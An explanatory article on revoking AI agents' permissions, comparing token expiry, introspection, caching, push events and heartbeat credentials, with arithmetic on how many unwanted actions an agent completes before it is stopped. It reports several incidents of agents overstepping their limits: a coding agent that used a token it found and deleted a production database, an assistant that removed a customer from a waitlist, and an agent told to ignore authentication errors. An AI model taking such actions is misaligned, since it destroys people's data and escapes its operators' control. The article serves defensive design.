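# Revoking AI agents' permissions in real time, compared with periodic monitoring

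## What an agent's permissions are and where they are checked

An AI agent is software, driven by an AI model, that takes actions in other systems through tools or programming interfaces. It can place orders, edit database records or send email if the receiving system accepts its credential, which is anything that serves as proof of permission, such as a token, key, certificate or logged-in session. Revocation means withdrawing a permission before it expires. This is awkward with agents because several systems accept an agent's credentials, and an operator has to get every one of them to refuse.

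Periodic monitoring is another way to keep an agent within its permissions: people or programs review logs, bills or permissions at set intervals, after the agent has acted. How much an organisation can expect from this or from real-time revocation depends on details that are easiest to see by following a single purchase.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a workshop manager sets up an agent to keep consumables in stock. The agent reads the stock database, orders whatever is running low from an outside supplier, and writes the expected delivery into the database. The manager gives it a weekly budget of $2,000 and a list of approved suppliers.

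The grant goes through the identity provider, the service that authenticates agents and issues their tokens. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online identity), separates two checks. The identity provider has to authenticate the agent software, and it also has to authenticate the human and record which permissions that human means to hand over. It then issues an access token, a temporary credential that states what its holder may do. The workshop's token might cover reading and writing stock quantities for one hour.

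South wants the token to identify the manager in one field and the agent in another, an arrangement known as "on-behalf-of". Without the agent's field, the agent's orders appear in a log as the manager's own. More importantly for revocation, nobody could block the agent without also blocking the manager.

The agent now sends its first request to the stock database, with the token attached, and a gateway in front of the database intercepts it. The gateway is an enforcement point, which is a gateway or service that allows or refuses a particular call. An enforcement point need not hold the rules itself. In the design that South describes, a separate policy decision point compares the request with the rules and returns "permit" or "deny", and the enforcement point carries out the answer. The advantage is that none of this depends on the AI model. If the model requests a write to the payroll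 table, the gateway refuses because the token covers only stock quantities, regardless of what text led the model to make the request.

Someone has to decide in advance whether the gateway will allow calls (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed) when it can't reach the decision service to check them. The workshop's gateway could reasonably fail open for calls that read stock levels and fail closed for any that spend money.

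The order itself goes to another company. South judges that existing standards work well for an agent using tools inside one organisation but have significant gaps once it acts across organisations. The supplier has its own enforcement point and its own rules about which credentials it accepts. It may accept only an API key, a fixed secret string that it gave the workshop years ago. A gateway on the workshop's side can swap the agent's token for that key, a technique that South describes approvingly as a bridge to older systems. The purchase then involves two credentials, and revoking the token leaves the key valid.

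Before the order goes out, a budget service compares its price with what remains of the $2,000. The $2,000 is a hard limit, meaning that the service checks it before each action and refuses any order that would exceed it. Two orders placed at the same moment could both pass against the same remaining balance, so the service also makes a reservation, setting aside part of the budget before an order starts so that no other action can use it. The manager also sets an alert threshold of $1,500, a level of spending below the limit that triggers a warning message.

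Some payment systems will require evidence of what the human asked for. South describes the Agent Payments Protocol, a Google design in which the user signs an Intent Mandate recording the general instruction and later a Cart Mandate approving the specific purchase. For pre-authorised tasks, the agent can generate the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase exactly meets the conditions of the Intent Mandate. An agent that restocks shelves overnight would presumably work this way, so no person would see the order before it reached the supplier, even if a carelessly written condition had made the order wrong.

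The supplier accepts the order, then the agent records the expected delivery in the stock database, which completes the purchase. If the manager had revoked the agent's access between those two steps, the order would have been an in-flight action, meaning one that a system has already accepted, queued or started when the revocation takes effect. The supplier would still ship the order, but the stock database would have no record of it, so the next agent or person to check the shelf count would probably order the same items again.

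### Where the permission sits

An enforcement point can look up an agent's permissions in an access control list, which is stored with the resource and records who may do what, or read them from a capability token that the agent carries. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a proposal from Accenture Labs, favours tokens because they scale better when agents are numerous and short-lived. In its example, a traveller signs a token that gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a trip. The coordinator then issues a narrower token, for $1,500, to an agent that places holds on flight seats. A service that receives such a token can check that each step only narrowed the authority.

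When permissions are kept in a list, an operator can revoke one by deleting its entry, and the next lookup fails. Tokens that services validate entirely on their own are harder to revoke. Subramanian and Sengupta call it "extremely hard or even impossible", and their remedy, checking online whether the token is still valid, slows every transaction. The propagation delay is the time from the order to revoke until the last enforcement point refuses the agent, so one slow service is enough to let the agent keep acting.

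How often a system checks permissions also matters. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that receives broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, and the agent keeps relying on cached "allow" decisions for account functions that should have required a check per request. In a real deployment built this way, a revocation would have no effect until the cache expired or somebody restarted the agent, even if the deployment had a policy, a gateway and a revocation procedure.

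Many deployments are cruder than the workshop's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards agency, reports that people commonly give agents their own login details, and that a long-lived API key is often the fastest way to get an agent running. Such a key doesn't verify who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or a log can call the service. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to control. South points out that they bypass interface-level authorisation, and that a service can hardly tell their actions from the user's. If the purchasing agent shopped through a browser under the manager's login, the only thing to revoke would be the manager's own session.

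At least one company runs a better design at scale. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, reports that the payments company Block combines standard identities for software with OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, in production. The survey treats this as one of the first real-world validations of the approach. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), which sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The same article reports that NIST concedes current standards and technology do not yet fully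 meet every tenet. Anyone building revocation now can design to these principles but will have to build some of the missing parts themselves.

### Four things people call stopping an agent

At the workshop, the manager sees an order for 400 boxes of drill bits and tells a technician to stop the agent. The technician could do this in four ways, each of which leaves something different running.

Ending the agent's process stops the program, but the agent's access token stays valid until it expires. If the workshop's servers restart crashed software automatically, the agent may be running again within seconds, still fully authorised. Anyone who has a copy of the token can also keep using it until it expires.

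Cancelling the task is less drastic because the agent stops the restocking job, but its process keeps running and its credentials stay valid for the next one. Cancellation relies on the agent's own software, which may check for a cancel instruction only between steps. If the agent has already handed a price comparison to another service, that service continues unless something forwards the cancellation to it.

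The identity provider revokes the credential by marking the token invalid and issuing no new one. The agent's process keeps running and may continue to retry its calls. Services that have not yet been notified of the revocation still accept the token, and the supplier's API key still works because it is a separate credential. South also distinguishes revocation, which ends the agent's active session, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and entitlements from every system. A compromised agent that has been revoked but not de-provisioned may keep its registration and trust relationships, and South considers it a dormant threat. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* similarly warns that slow decommissioning can leave lingering access and unintended agent activity.

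The technician can also have the enforcement point refuse the agent's next action. For calls that pass through that gateway, this measure matters most because it works whether or not the process is alive and whether or not the token is formally valid. But the agent keeps running and can try routes that don't pass through the gateway, and NIST warns that even a strictly limited agent may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain privileges. None of the four measures undoes the order for drill bits once the supplier has accepted it.

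Revoking a permission has no effect unless a service refuses the requests that depend on it. In Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, the user makes an emergency stop by revoking the coordinator's token. When a booking request arrives, the booking service follows the chain of grants back, finds the revoked one and denies the request. If the service skipped that lookup, revoking the token would not prevent the booking.

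### Why a slow stop costs more with an agent

The exposure window runs from an agent's first unwanted action until the agent can no longer act. If a human buyer starts placing bad orders, a firm can often tolerate a window of an afternoon, because one person can place only a limited number of orders in that time.

An agent may act much faster than a person. South gives the hypothetical example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction to reallocate a budget into hundreds of calls within seconds. NIST also asserts, without giving figures, that agents can far surpass humans in speed and scale. The general claim seems sound, but the size of any resulting loss depends on call rates, prices and delays, which differ between deployments.

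Agents also run unsupervised for long stretches. South gives the example of an agent that spends days or weeks onboarding a new employee. The job outlasts any token tied to a user's session, so the agent needs a durable identity of its own. An attacker who takes over that identity also benefits from its durability. Agents can also delegate some of their authority to other agents, jobs or services, which can keep their access after the original agent is removed. Withdrawing even a single delegation is tricky. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that common methods can cut off agents that still hold authority from elsewhere, or miss agents in another organisation that should have lost it.

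Sometimes an agent cannot undo its actions. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relayed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes beyond the permitted timeframe. In the process, it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

A purchasing agent's actions can be easier for the operator to check than a human buyer's. A human buyer can always bypass the software by picking up a phone, but the agent has to go through software interfaces, where an enforcement point, if installed, can check every call the agent makes.

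### Controls, records and alerts

A real-time control acts before an action or within seconds of it. Examples are the hard limit on the workshop's budget and a revocation that reaches the gateway quickly. Periodic monitoring means reviewing a record of the action later. On Friday the manager checks the supplier's invoice and finds the drill bits that the agent ordered on Tuesday. They have already been delivered, but the manager may return them, tighten a rule, or revoke the agent's permission in time to prevent next Tuesday's order.

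An alert is a message and does not stop an agent, though its speed can make it seem like a real-time control. When spending passes $1,500, the manager's phone buzzes, but the agent keeps ordering until somebody reads the message, decides what to do and gives the order to revoke, and the propagation delay has passed. If the manager is asleep, only the hard limit at $2,000 ends the spending. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published in July, accordingly lists alerts and logging separately from mechanisms to interrupt or halt an agent.

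Requiring a person's approval before every action would, at least in theory, let people stop an agent before it acts. NIST objects that this causes consent fatigue, in which users who face constant prompts get into the habit of clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. South shares this concern and argues that fast-moving agents should operate within limits that the service enforces automatically, such as a budget or a set of approved targets.

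Those limits matter because checking a permission does not help when the permission is too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance includes a scenario with a procurement agent much like the workshop's, but with wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed every action, so the organisation detects the attack late. A gateway that checked each payment against the agent's permissions in real time would also have let it through, because the permissions covered it. A cap on each payment and a fixed list of payees would have limited what the attacker could take, even without monitoring.

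## How much an agent can do before it is stopped

Before building anything, an operator can estimate how many unwanted actions an agent could take before a revocation stops it, and use that estimate to work out how fast revocation has to be.

### The exposure formula

The exposure window has three parts. The detection delay, D, runs from the first unwanted action until a person or a program notices it. The decision delay, H, runs from then until somebody, or an automatic rule, orders the revocation. The rest is the propagation delay, P, which starts with that order. With the delays in minutes and r unwanted actions a minute,

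unwanted actions ≈ r × (D + H + P) + q

where q is the number of in-flight actions, counted separately because r covers only those that the agent completes during the window.

Operators rarely know what share of an agent's calls would be unwanted, so the cautious choice for r is the agent's total call rate. Because a compromised agent may make calls faster than usual, the highest rate the gateway permits is a safer figure than last month's average.

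Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, trace this way of adding up delays to "time-based security", which the security writer Winn Schwartau introduced in 1999. In Schwartau's example, robbers smash the window of a jewellery shop, and the alarm and the police take 121 seconds to respond. The robbers have all of that time if the glass offers no resistance, but the robbery fails if the glass holds for longer. Farhang and Grossklags also studied a public database of breaches up to 2016. In the 150 malware and hacking incidents with an exact discovery time, discovery took 198 days on average. Those incidents are too old to be strong evidence about agents, but they show how large D can get when nobody is watching for breaches.

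*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the closest version written for agents, multiplying an agent's speed by the lifetime of its token. It counts only r × P because it starts counting when the authority revokes the credential. An operator who used this figure alone would leave out everything the agent did before anyone noticed.

### How long a periodic review takes to notice

If a program reviews the logs every T minutes and each record takes L minutes to reach it, the delay D between an unwanted action and its review is L plus the time from the record's arrival to the next review. If the action falls at a random moment in the cycle, that time averages T/2, so D averages T/2 + L. At worst, the record arrives just after a review, and D is T + L.

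The assumption that things go wrong at a random moment can easily fail. If the review runs at midnight on logs that arrive an hour late, a job that goes wrong at 23:05 every night will go unnoticed for almost 25 hours each time. An attacker who knows the timetable can pick that moment.

The formula also assumes that the first review of the record catches the problem. If each review has only a 50% chance of catching it, D grows by one review interval on average, which means another day of unwanted actions if reviews are daily.

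The same arithmetic applies to enforcement points that poll for revocations at intervals. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes an experimental gateway for agents that manage cloud systems. In one test, the gateway polled a revocation service every 5 seconds and took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 seconds at most, to start refusing all requests. That is about half the interval on average and the whole interval at worst, plus a little network time.

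### Four controls on the same agent

Suppose an agent makes 30 calls a minute, all of them unwanted once it goes wrong. A person needs 5 minutes to decide what to do. The services accept the agent's token until it expires, which is 60 minutes after the person orders the revocation. Nothing is in flight, so q is zero.

An hour is a realistic estimate of how long an agent could keep its access after an administrator revokes it. Microsoft says that, by default, users of its 365 services could keep access for up to an hour after revocation. This is the upper end of the range, since a token that the agent renews every hour would have 30 minutes left on average when access was revoked.

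| Control | D (minutes) | H | P | Unwanted calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily review, logs one hour late | 780 | 5 | 60 | 25,350 |
| Hourly review, logs 15 minutes late | 45 | 5 | 60 | 3,300 |
| Alert after 10 seconds, a person decides | 0.17 | 5 | 60 | 1,955 |
| Same alert, automatic revocation, 60-second cache | 0.17 | 0 | 1 | 35 |

The two reviews use the average D. At worst the daily review allows 46,950 calls and the hourly one 4,200.

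Moving from a daily review to an hourly one with fresher logs prevents 22,050 calls on average, and may only require a change of schedule. A ten-second alert detects the problem 270 times faster than the hourly review, but reduces the number of calls by only 41%. The agent still makes 1,955 calls, of which 5 come before the alert and 150 while a person decides what to do. It makes the other 1,800 after the order to revoke, because the services continue to accept its token for another hour.

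A fast alert therefore does little if the token stays valid long after it. An operator who kept the hourly review but cut propagation to one minute would face 1,530 calls, fewer than with the ten-second alert and the long token. Combining the alert with the one-minute cache reduces the figure to 185, with a person taking 5 minutes to decide. Automating the decision then removes another 150. With the alert and an automated decision but the long token, the agent would still make 1,805 calls. An operator who can make only one improvement should shorten the largest of the three delays, which here is the propagation delay, P, for every control except the daily review.

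Vendors have shortened P. Microsoft's identity service now notifies other services when an account loses access. The company aims for near real time but warns that the event may take up to 15 minutes to propagate. Added to the ten-second alert and the time a person takes to decide, a 15-minute delay would allow 605 calls.

Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations each credential allows. After n operations, the agent must renew the credential with the issuing authority, which refuses if the credential has been revoked. The agent can therefore make at most n more calls with that credential after revocation, however fast it works. He simulated a sales agent making 100 calls per time step. A token lasting 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised calls, while a credential limited to 50 operations allowed 50. Because the simulated agent works at a constant speed, the results match his formulas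 exactly. They confirm the arithmetic more than they predict how a real deployment would behave.

In the worked case, a 50-call credential would limit the agent to at most 50 calls after the revocation order, instead of 1,800. Including the calls made during the alert and the person's response, the total would be at most 205. The agent would have to contact the authority one extra time for every 50 calls. The credential would not reduce D or H, because the authority would keep renewing it until somebody ordered the revocation.

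The figure for q may also be too low. If 200 calls are waiting in a queue that nobody can cancel, the best row of the table becomes 235. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token, or authorised a long-lived job that never checks the original token again. A job that only finishes its existing work adds to q. If it keeps starting new work, the propagation delay continues even if every gateway refuses the original token.

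### From a tolerable loss to a required speed

The formula is more useful backwards. If N is the number of unwanted actions that the organisation can bear, then

largest acceptable D + H + P = (N − q) / r

Suppose the agent edits customer records at 30 a minute. Correcting a wrong edit costs $2 of staff time, and the business can bear a loss of $1,000, so N is 500. With 20 edits usually in the queue, the whole window can last (500 − 20) / 30 = 16 minutes.

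The operator then divides those 16 minutes among the three delays, using the worst case for each because the wait for a review is longer than average about half the time. A token with an hour left before it expires exceeds the limit by itself, however good the alerts are. A one-minute cache and a five-minute human decision leave 10 minutes for detection. A review every 8 minutes just meets the requirement if logs arrive 2 minutes late, but no review schedule can meet it if they arrive 15 minutes late.

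A design that meets the 16-minute requirement can later fail it even if nobody changes the controls. If the agent's rate doubles to 60 edits a minute, the window shrinks to 8 minutes and leaves only 2 for detection, which the log delay alone uses up. The decision delay also varies with the time of day. An operator at a desk may decide within five minutes during the day, but if the same person takes 40 minutes to respond at 3 a.m., the design fails the requirement every night.

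When stopping the agent would take longer than the permitted window, the operator can slow the agent down, which lengthens the window proportionally, or automate the decision to stop it. Otherwise, the operator needs a control that applies before the agent acts, such as a budget or an approval requirement.

### When one action is too many

If a single action can do more damage than the organisation can bear, N is zero and no delay is short enough. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and a single API call to the hosting company, Railway. According to Railway's account, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent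 had found a long-lived token on the user's machine with full access to the user's Railway account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it.

An alert after ten seconds would have arrived too late. The best control in the table would also have acted too late, because it lets 35 calls through and this agent needed only one.

Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, though the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Railway has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because it kept separate disaster backups off site. The recovery did not depend on how quickly any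 access was revoked.

Railway's remedy was to delay deletions. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a deletion through the programming interface now takes 48 hours to become final, as it already did in the dashboard. Like Schwartau's stronger glass, the delay leaves more time to respond, so slower controls can be adequate. A daily review using logs that arrive an hour late would detect a deletion within 25 hours, leaving at least 23 hours to undo it. A weekday-only review could miss a Friday deletion until Monday, up to 73 hours later, when the data would be gone.

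Not every action can have a waiting period of this kind. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records keeps that information even after its credential is revoked. An email to a customer can't be taken back once it is sent, either. He also concedes that a limit on the number of operations doesn't account for how harmful each one is, and that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging ones. For actions like these, the enforcement point has to refuse the call beforehand, because no later control can undo it.

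Slow review is enough for much other work. If the workshop's purchasing agent places three orders a day and the supplier takes returns for two weeks, then with a daily review and a one-hour token the agent can place at most three or four bad orders before it is stopped. The workshop can return all of them, so a ten-second alert would save it little more than return postage. The same agent might need a much faster control on changes to the supplier's bank details, since one wrong change could misdirect every later payment.

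### Published targets

Most published speed requirements cover only one of the three delays. The AEGIS Initiative's *AIAM-1* (2026), a specification for managing agents' identities and access, requires that a command to halt everything an agent does (a "kill switch") take effect at every enforcement point within 60 seconds of being issued. This limit does not apply to ordinary revocation of a session or a single permission, for which implementers may choose their own maximum delay if they publish it.

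The document's standing is weak. It is a version 0.1 draft from April 2026, and *RFC-0019*, the proposal that introduces it, lists the absence of any implementation among its drawbacks (Tannenbaum, 2026). There is no official test suite yet, and the AEGIS Initiative itself advises treating self-declared conformance as "indicative rather than authoritative". The draft is also in tension with itself, because it forbids using a revoked credential for any action not yet committed when the credential was revoked, but acknowledges that an enforcement point may go on permitting the agent until notice of the revocation reaches it.

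A product that met the 60-second ceiling would satisfy only part of a speed requirement, because the ceiling limits P but not the time the operator takes to notice the problem or press the switch. In 60 seconds, the agent in the worked case could make 30 calls, and an agent that makes 100 calls a second could make 6,000.

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) sets stricter targets for riskier operations, which fits the arithmetic better. For the lowest tier, services may rely on a published list of revoked agents that must be updated within 15 minutes. An agent making 30 calls a minute could make 450 calls in that time. For sensitive operations, services must check the agent's status live at every interaction. This is also a draft, written by an individual, and it expires on 12 December 2026 unless somebody renews or replaces it.

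Financial trading has had binding rules for years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, which deals with much of q. Its chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems* limits D by requiring real-time alerts within five seconds of the event. The regulation also requires checks before each order and controls after the trade. It sets no number for H, but firms must take remedial action "as soon as possible" after an alert, so each firm has to work out how many minutes it can allow.

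## Choosing how each service learns that a permission has ended

The propagation delay, P, depends mainly on how notice of a revocation reaches the gateways and services that accept the agent's token. Operators can shorten P a great deal, but the faster methods need more traffic or make every call depend on another server.

To compare the methods, take a company with 1,000 agents that each make one call every two seconds. Its 50 gateways handle 500 calls a second in total.

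### Waiting for tokens to expire

A self-contained token holds the agent's identity and permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's digital signature. A gateway verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, compares the expiry time with its own clock, and allows or refuses the call without contacting any other service. When the token expires, the agent requests a new one from the identity provider. If somebody revokes the agent's permission before then, the agent keeps its access until the token expires and the identity provider refuses to issue another.

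At worst, the agent renews its token just before the revocation and keeps access for the token's whole lifetime. Renewals put little load on the identity provider. With 60-minute tokens, the 1,000 agents make about 0.28 renewals a second (1,000 / 3,600). With 5-minute tokens, they make about 3.3 (1,000 / 300). Switching to the shorter tokens therefore adds about three requests a second and cuts the worst case by 55 minutes.

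These averages assume that renewals arrive evenly. If a scheduler starts all 1,000 agents at 9:00, their renewals may arrive together every five minutes, and an identity provider sized for 3.3 requests a second could fail. Programming each agent to renew at a random time shortly before expiry spreads the load.

*Continuous access evaluation*, Microsoft's guide to its revocation system, reports that the company tried short token lifetimes and found that they worsened user experience and reliability without eliminating the risk. Subramanian and Sengupta nevertheless suggest giving agents tokens that last about five minutes, provided that transactions finish quickly. An agent's software can renew a token in the background, so the effect on user experience is probably less of a problem for agents.

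Short-lived tokens still make agents more vulnerable to outages. If the identity provider fails, all agents with 5-minute tokens stop within five minutes, and half stop within the first two and a half. With 60-minute tokens, a ten-minute outage stops only about one agent in six.

### What an OAuth revocation request achieves

OAuth's standard for revoking tokens, RFC 7009, does not solve this problem by itself, because the services that accept a token take no part in the revocation. The client, which is the software that holds the token, notifies the issuer (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). It does this by sending the token to a revocation address at the issuer, which then marks the token invalid.

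Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* that, according to the standard, some servers may learn of a revocation later than others. How soon a revocation takes effect depends on how each service interacts with the issuer. A successful reply to a revocation request therefore means only that the issuer has changed its record. If the gateways check that record on every call, the agent's next call fails, but if they validate self-contained tokens themselves, the revoked token works until it expires.

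Even then, the operator should revoke the agent's refresh token, the longer-lived credential the agent exchanges for new access tokens. The agent then loses access when its current access token expires.

The request also names a single credential. According to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, revoking that credential is effective when every use of it passes through the issuer and the revocation also covers any credentials derived from it.

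### Asking the issuer on every call

Another OAuth standard, introspection (RFC 7662), lets a gateway check with the issuer whether a token is still active. The gateway sends the token to the issuer and holds the agent's call until it gets an answer, then allows or refuses the call. P shrinks to roughly the time one query takes, provided all the issuer's servers have the updated record.

The company in the example would need 500 checks a second, which is 150 times the load of renewing 5-minute tokens and 1,800 times the load of renewing 60-minute ones. If the services also looked up every token above the agent's own in the delegation chain, as in Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, chains of four tokens would require 2,000 lookups a second, and each call would take longer.

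Waiting for a status check matters less for agents than for ordinary software because AI models are slow. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) tested agents whose model took 1.3 to 8.9 seconds per call. A 50-millisecond status check would have lengthened even the fastest call by less than 4%. Subramanian and Sengupta also judge the extra delay acceptable in most cases.

An issuer outage is the bigger worry because each gateway then has to fail open or fail closed on every call, with no recent response to fall back on.

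### Keeping answers and downloading lists

A gateway can reduce the load by caching, which means storing each answer for a while and reusing it. With a 60-second cache, the gateway checks an agent's permission once, then uses the stored answer for that agent's next 30 or so calls. If each agent uses one gateway, the company's 500 checks a second fall to about 17. If each agent spreads its calls over five gateways with separate caches, the figure rises to about 83.

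At worst, the gateway fetches an answer just before the revocation and relies on it for the full 60 seconds. Cache times also add up. If the gateway and the decision service behind it each keep answers for 60 seconds, a revoked agent may keep access for two minutes, and an operator who looks only at the gateway's settings will underestimate P by half. If an agent makes a call every five minutes, a 60-second cache is no use, because each answer expires before the next call. The operator might as well turn the cache off for that agent to make revocation faster.

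With a status list, the issuer publishes a signed list of every credential's current status, and each gateway downloads it at intervals and looks tokens up locally. The number of downloads depends on the number of gateways, not the number of calls they handle. If the company's 50 gateways download the list every 30 seconds, the issuer serves about 1.7 downloads a second. The worst-case delay is the interval between downloads plus the time the issuer takes to publish a new list.

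The lists can be large. Liu and colleagues modelled gateways that downloaded one every ten seconds, and each gateway received 750,000 bytes during the simulated run. Of the alternatives that reached every gateway quickly, the one that used the least data needed under 4,000 bytes. Subramanian and Sengupta mention a more compact technique, the cryptographic accumulator, in which the issuer publishes one short value and a service checks mathematically that a token is still in the valid set, but they concede that the cryptography is complex to manage.

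Unlike asking the issuer on every call, checking a downloaded list still works when the issuer is offline. But the gateway needs a maximum age for the list. Without one, a gateway that lost its connection would keep accepting a revoked token until the token expired, and would show no error.

### Sending the news to each service

In a push system, the services subscribe to the identity provider, which sends them a message when somebody revokes a permission. On a day without revocations, this causes almost no traffic. One revocation in the example takes 50 messages, one for each gateway. Revoking all 1,000 agents separately takes 50,000, so a company that may need to stop all its agents at once should have a single message that covers them all.

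A pushed message can revoke a permission within seconds, but if it doesn't arrive, the gateway accepts the token until it expires. Push therefore needs reasonably short token lifetimes as a backup. Liu and colleagues demonstrated with real servers that a server can also acknowledge a message but fail to pass it on to the gateways.

Microsoft runs a large push system, Continuous Access Evaluation, for Entra, the identity service behind Microsoft 365. Insinuator dates the system's general release to January 2022. According to Microsoft, when an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra sends an event to services such as Exchange, which handles email. When the user's software next presents its token, the service finds this event, refuses the call and sends the software back to Entra for a new token. Entra then applies its current rules and asks the user to sign in again.

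The company's stated delays vary greatly with the kind of change:

| Change in Microsoft Entra | Stated delay |
|---|---|
| Administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions | Near real time, up to 15 minutes |
| User moves outside the permitted network addresses | Immediate |
| Administrator changes an access policy | Up to a day, in some cases cut to 2 hours |
| Administrator changes a group's membership | Up to a day |
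| Administrator re-enables an account just after disabling it | Typically 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 in Exchange |

When an administrator removes an account from a group, the account's access could continue until the next day, even though the administrator may think it has ended. Microsoft's remedy is to also revoke the user's sessions, which forces the services to apply the new membership. The last row matters for false alarms because an account disabled by mistake may stay locked out for more than half an hour after the mistake is corrected.

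Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page for Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, confirms that without this system the delay of up to an hour returns. Microsoft's figures range from no delay to a day, so operators on Amazon's or Google's cloud should check separately how long issued credentials last and how long policy and group changes take to apply.

Push also affects how long tokens should last. Microsoft's *Resilience with continuous access evaluation* explains that Entra can issue longer-lived tokens, lasting up to 28 hours in sessions that use the system, because applications can reject them before they expire. This helps in an outage, since software that renews its token once a day is unlikely to need a new one while the identity provider is down. Microsoft maintains that security doesn't suffer, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and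 Microsoft 365* (2026) warns that longer lifetimes "aren't necessarily good". The warning seems fair, because if an event goes missing, a 28-hour token may keep working for more than a day, whereas an ordinary token would expire within about an hour.

Push revocation covers less for agents than for people. An agent often signs in with a "workload identity", which belongs to software. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, push revocation for these identities works only on calls to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365 data. It requires the developer to opt in and excludes managed identities, which are common for programs running on Microsoft's cloud. Revocation happens when somebody disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft's risk detection rates it as high risk.

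An agent that meets these conditions can lose access quickly. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an application's identity as compromised, after which Entra revokes its access without waiting 60 to 90 minutes for the token to expire. This works only if the application's token contains the `xms_cc` field, so an operator should decode one of the agent's tokens to check for it.

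A live test is better still. In an afternoon, an operator can disable a test agent and time how long its calls keep succeeding. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes an older experiment that deleted the identity of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft tool, and then continued to make requests with it. Microsoft now lists deletion among the supported events, so the behaviour may have changed.

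### Requiring a heartbeat

All of these methods except expiry need a signal to reach the gateway before access ends. Under Deochake's proposal, an agent instead loses access when it stops receiving proof that its permission continues. The proof is a heartbeat, a short signed message that a parent (the agent or service in charge of the others) sends every ten seconds.

To make a call, a sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to its own credential and signs the bundle together with a random number that the gateway has just supplied, which prevents a thief from reusing an old bundle. The gateway verifies both signatures, confirms that the heartbeat comes from the right parent, and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than 30 seconds old. It can do all this without contacting anyone because it already has the parent's public key. An operator revokes the whole group by stopping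 the heartbeats, or a single sub-agent by no longer sending them to it.

The worst-case delay is the maximum age plus one interval (30 + 10 = 40 seconds), plus any clock error. In Deochake's test of these settings, the last successful call came 39.2 seconds after revocation. He describes this as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, based on tokens that last an hour. Compared with 5-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold.

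Deochake also tried the scheme on five AI agents, with shorter settings that gave a worst case of 20 seconds. After he shut down their coordinator, agents with one-hour tokens made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test and could have continued for almost another hour. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the shorter window explains the whole difference. In a further test, Deochake gave an agent a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors. It kept trying, but the check refused all ten attempts. He summarises the result as zero calls after revocation, which is true only once the last heartbeat has gone stale, since the agents that needed heartbeats still made 48 calls after the shutdown.

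For the company with 1,000 agents, heartbeats would total 100 messages, or about 17 kilobytes, a second. Each verification took about 0.2 milliseconds in Deochake's benchmark, so checking 500 calls a second would occupy roughly a tenth of one processor core.

If no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds, every agent stops, including those nobody wanted to revoke. Deochake concedes that this is unacceptable for critical work. Occasional losses do less harm. In his simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats at random caused gateways to refuse 0.15% of legitimate attempts, because an agent can miss several heartbeats in a row before the last one it received is too old. Sending heartbeats by two separate routes reduced the refusals to 0.01%.

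His other remedies lengthen P. A grace period of three heartbeats raises the worst case from 40 to 70 seconds. A parent can also hand out heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection, but if it hands out ten minutes' worth, a revocation may take about ten minutes.

Accurate clocks also become critical. If a gateway's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the worst-case delay rises to 70 seconds, and if it runs fast, the gateway may refuse legitimate agents. Ordinary time synchronisation keeps errors to a fraction of a second, so these problems should arise only where synchronisation has failed.

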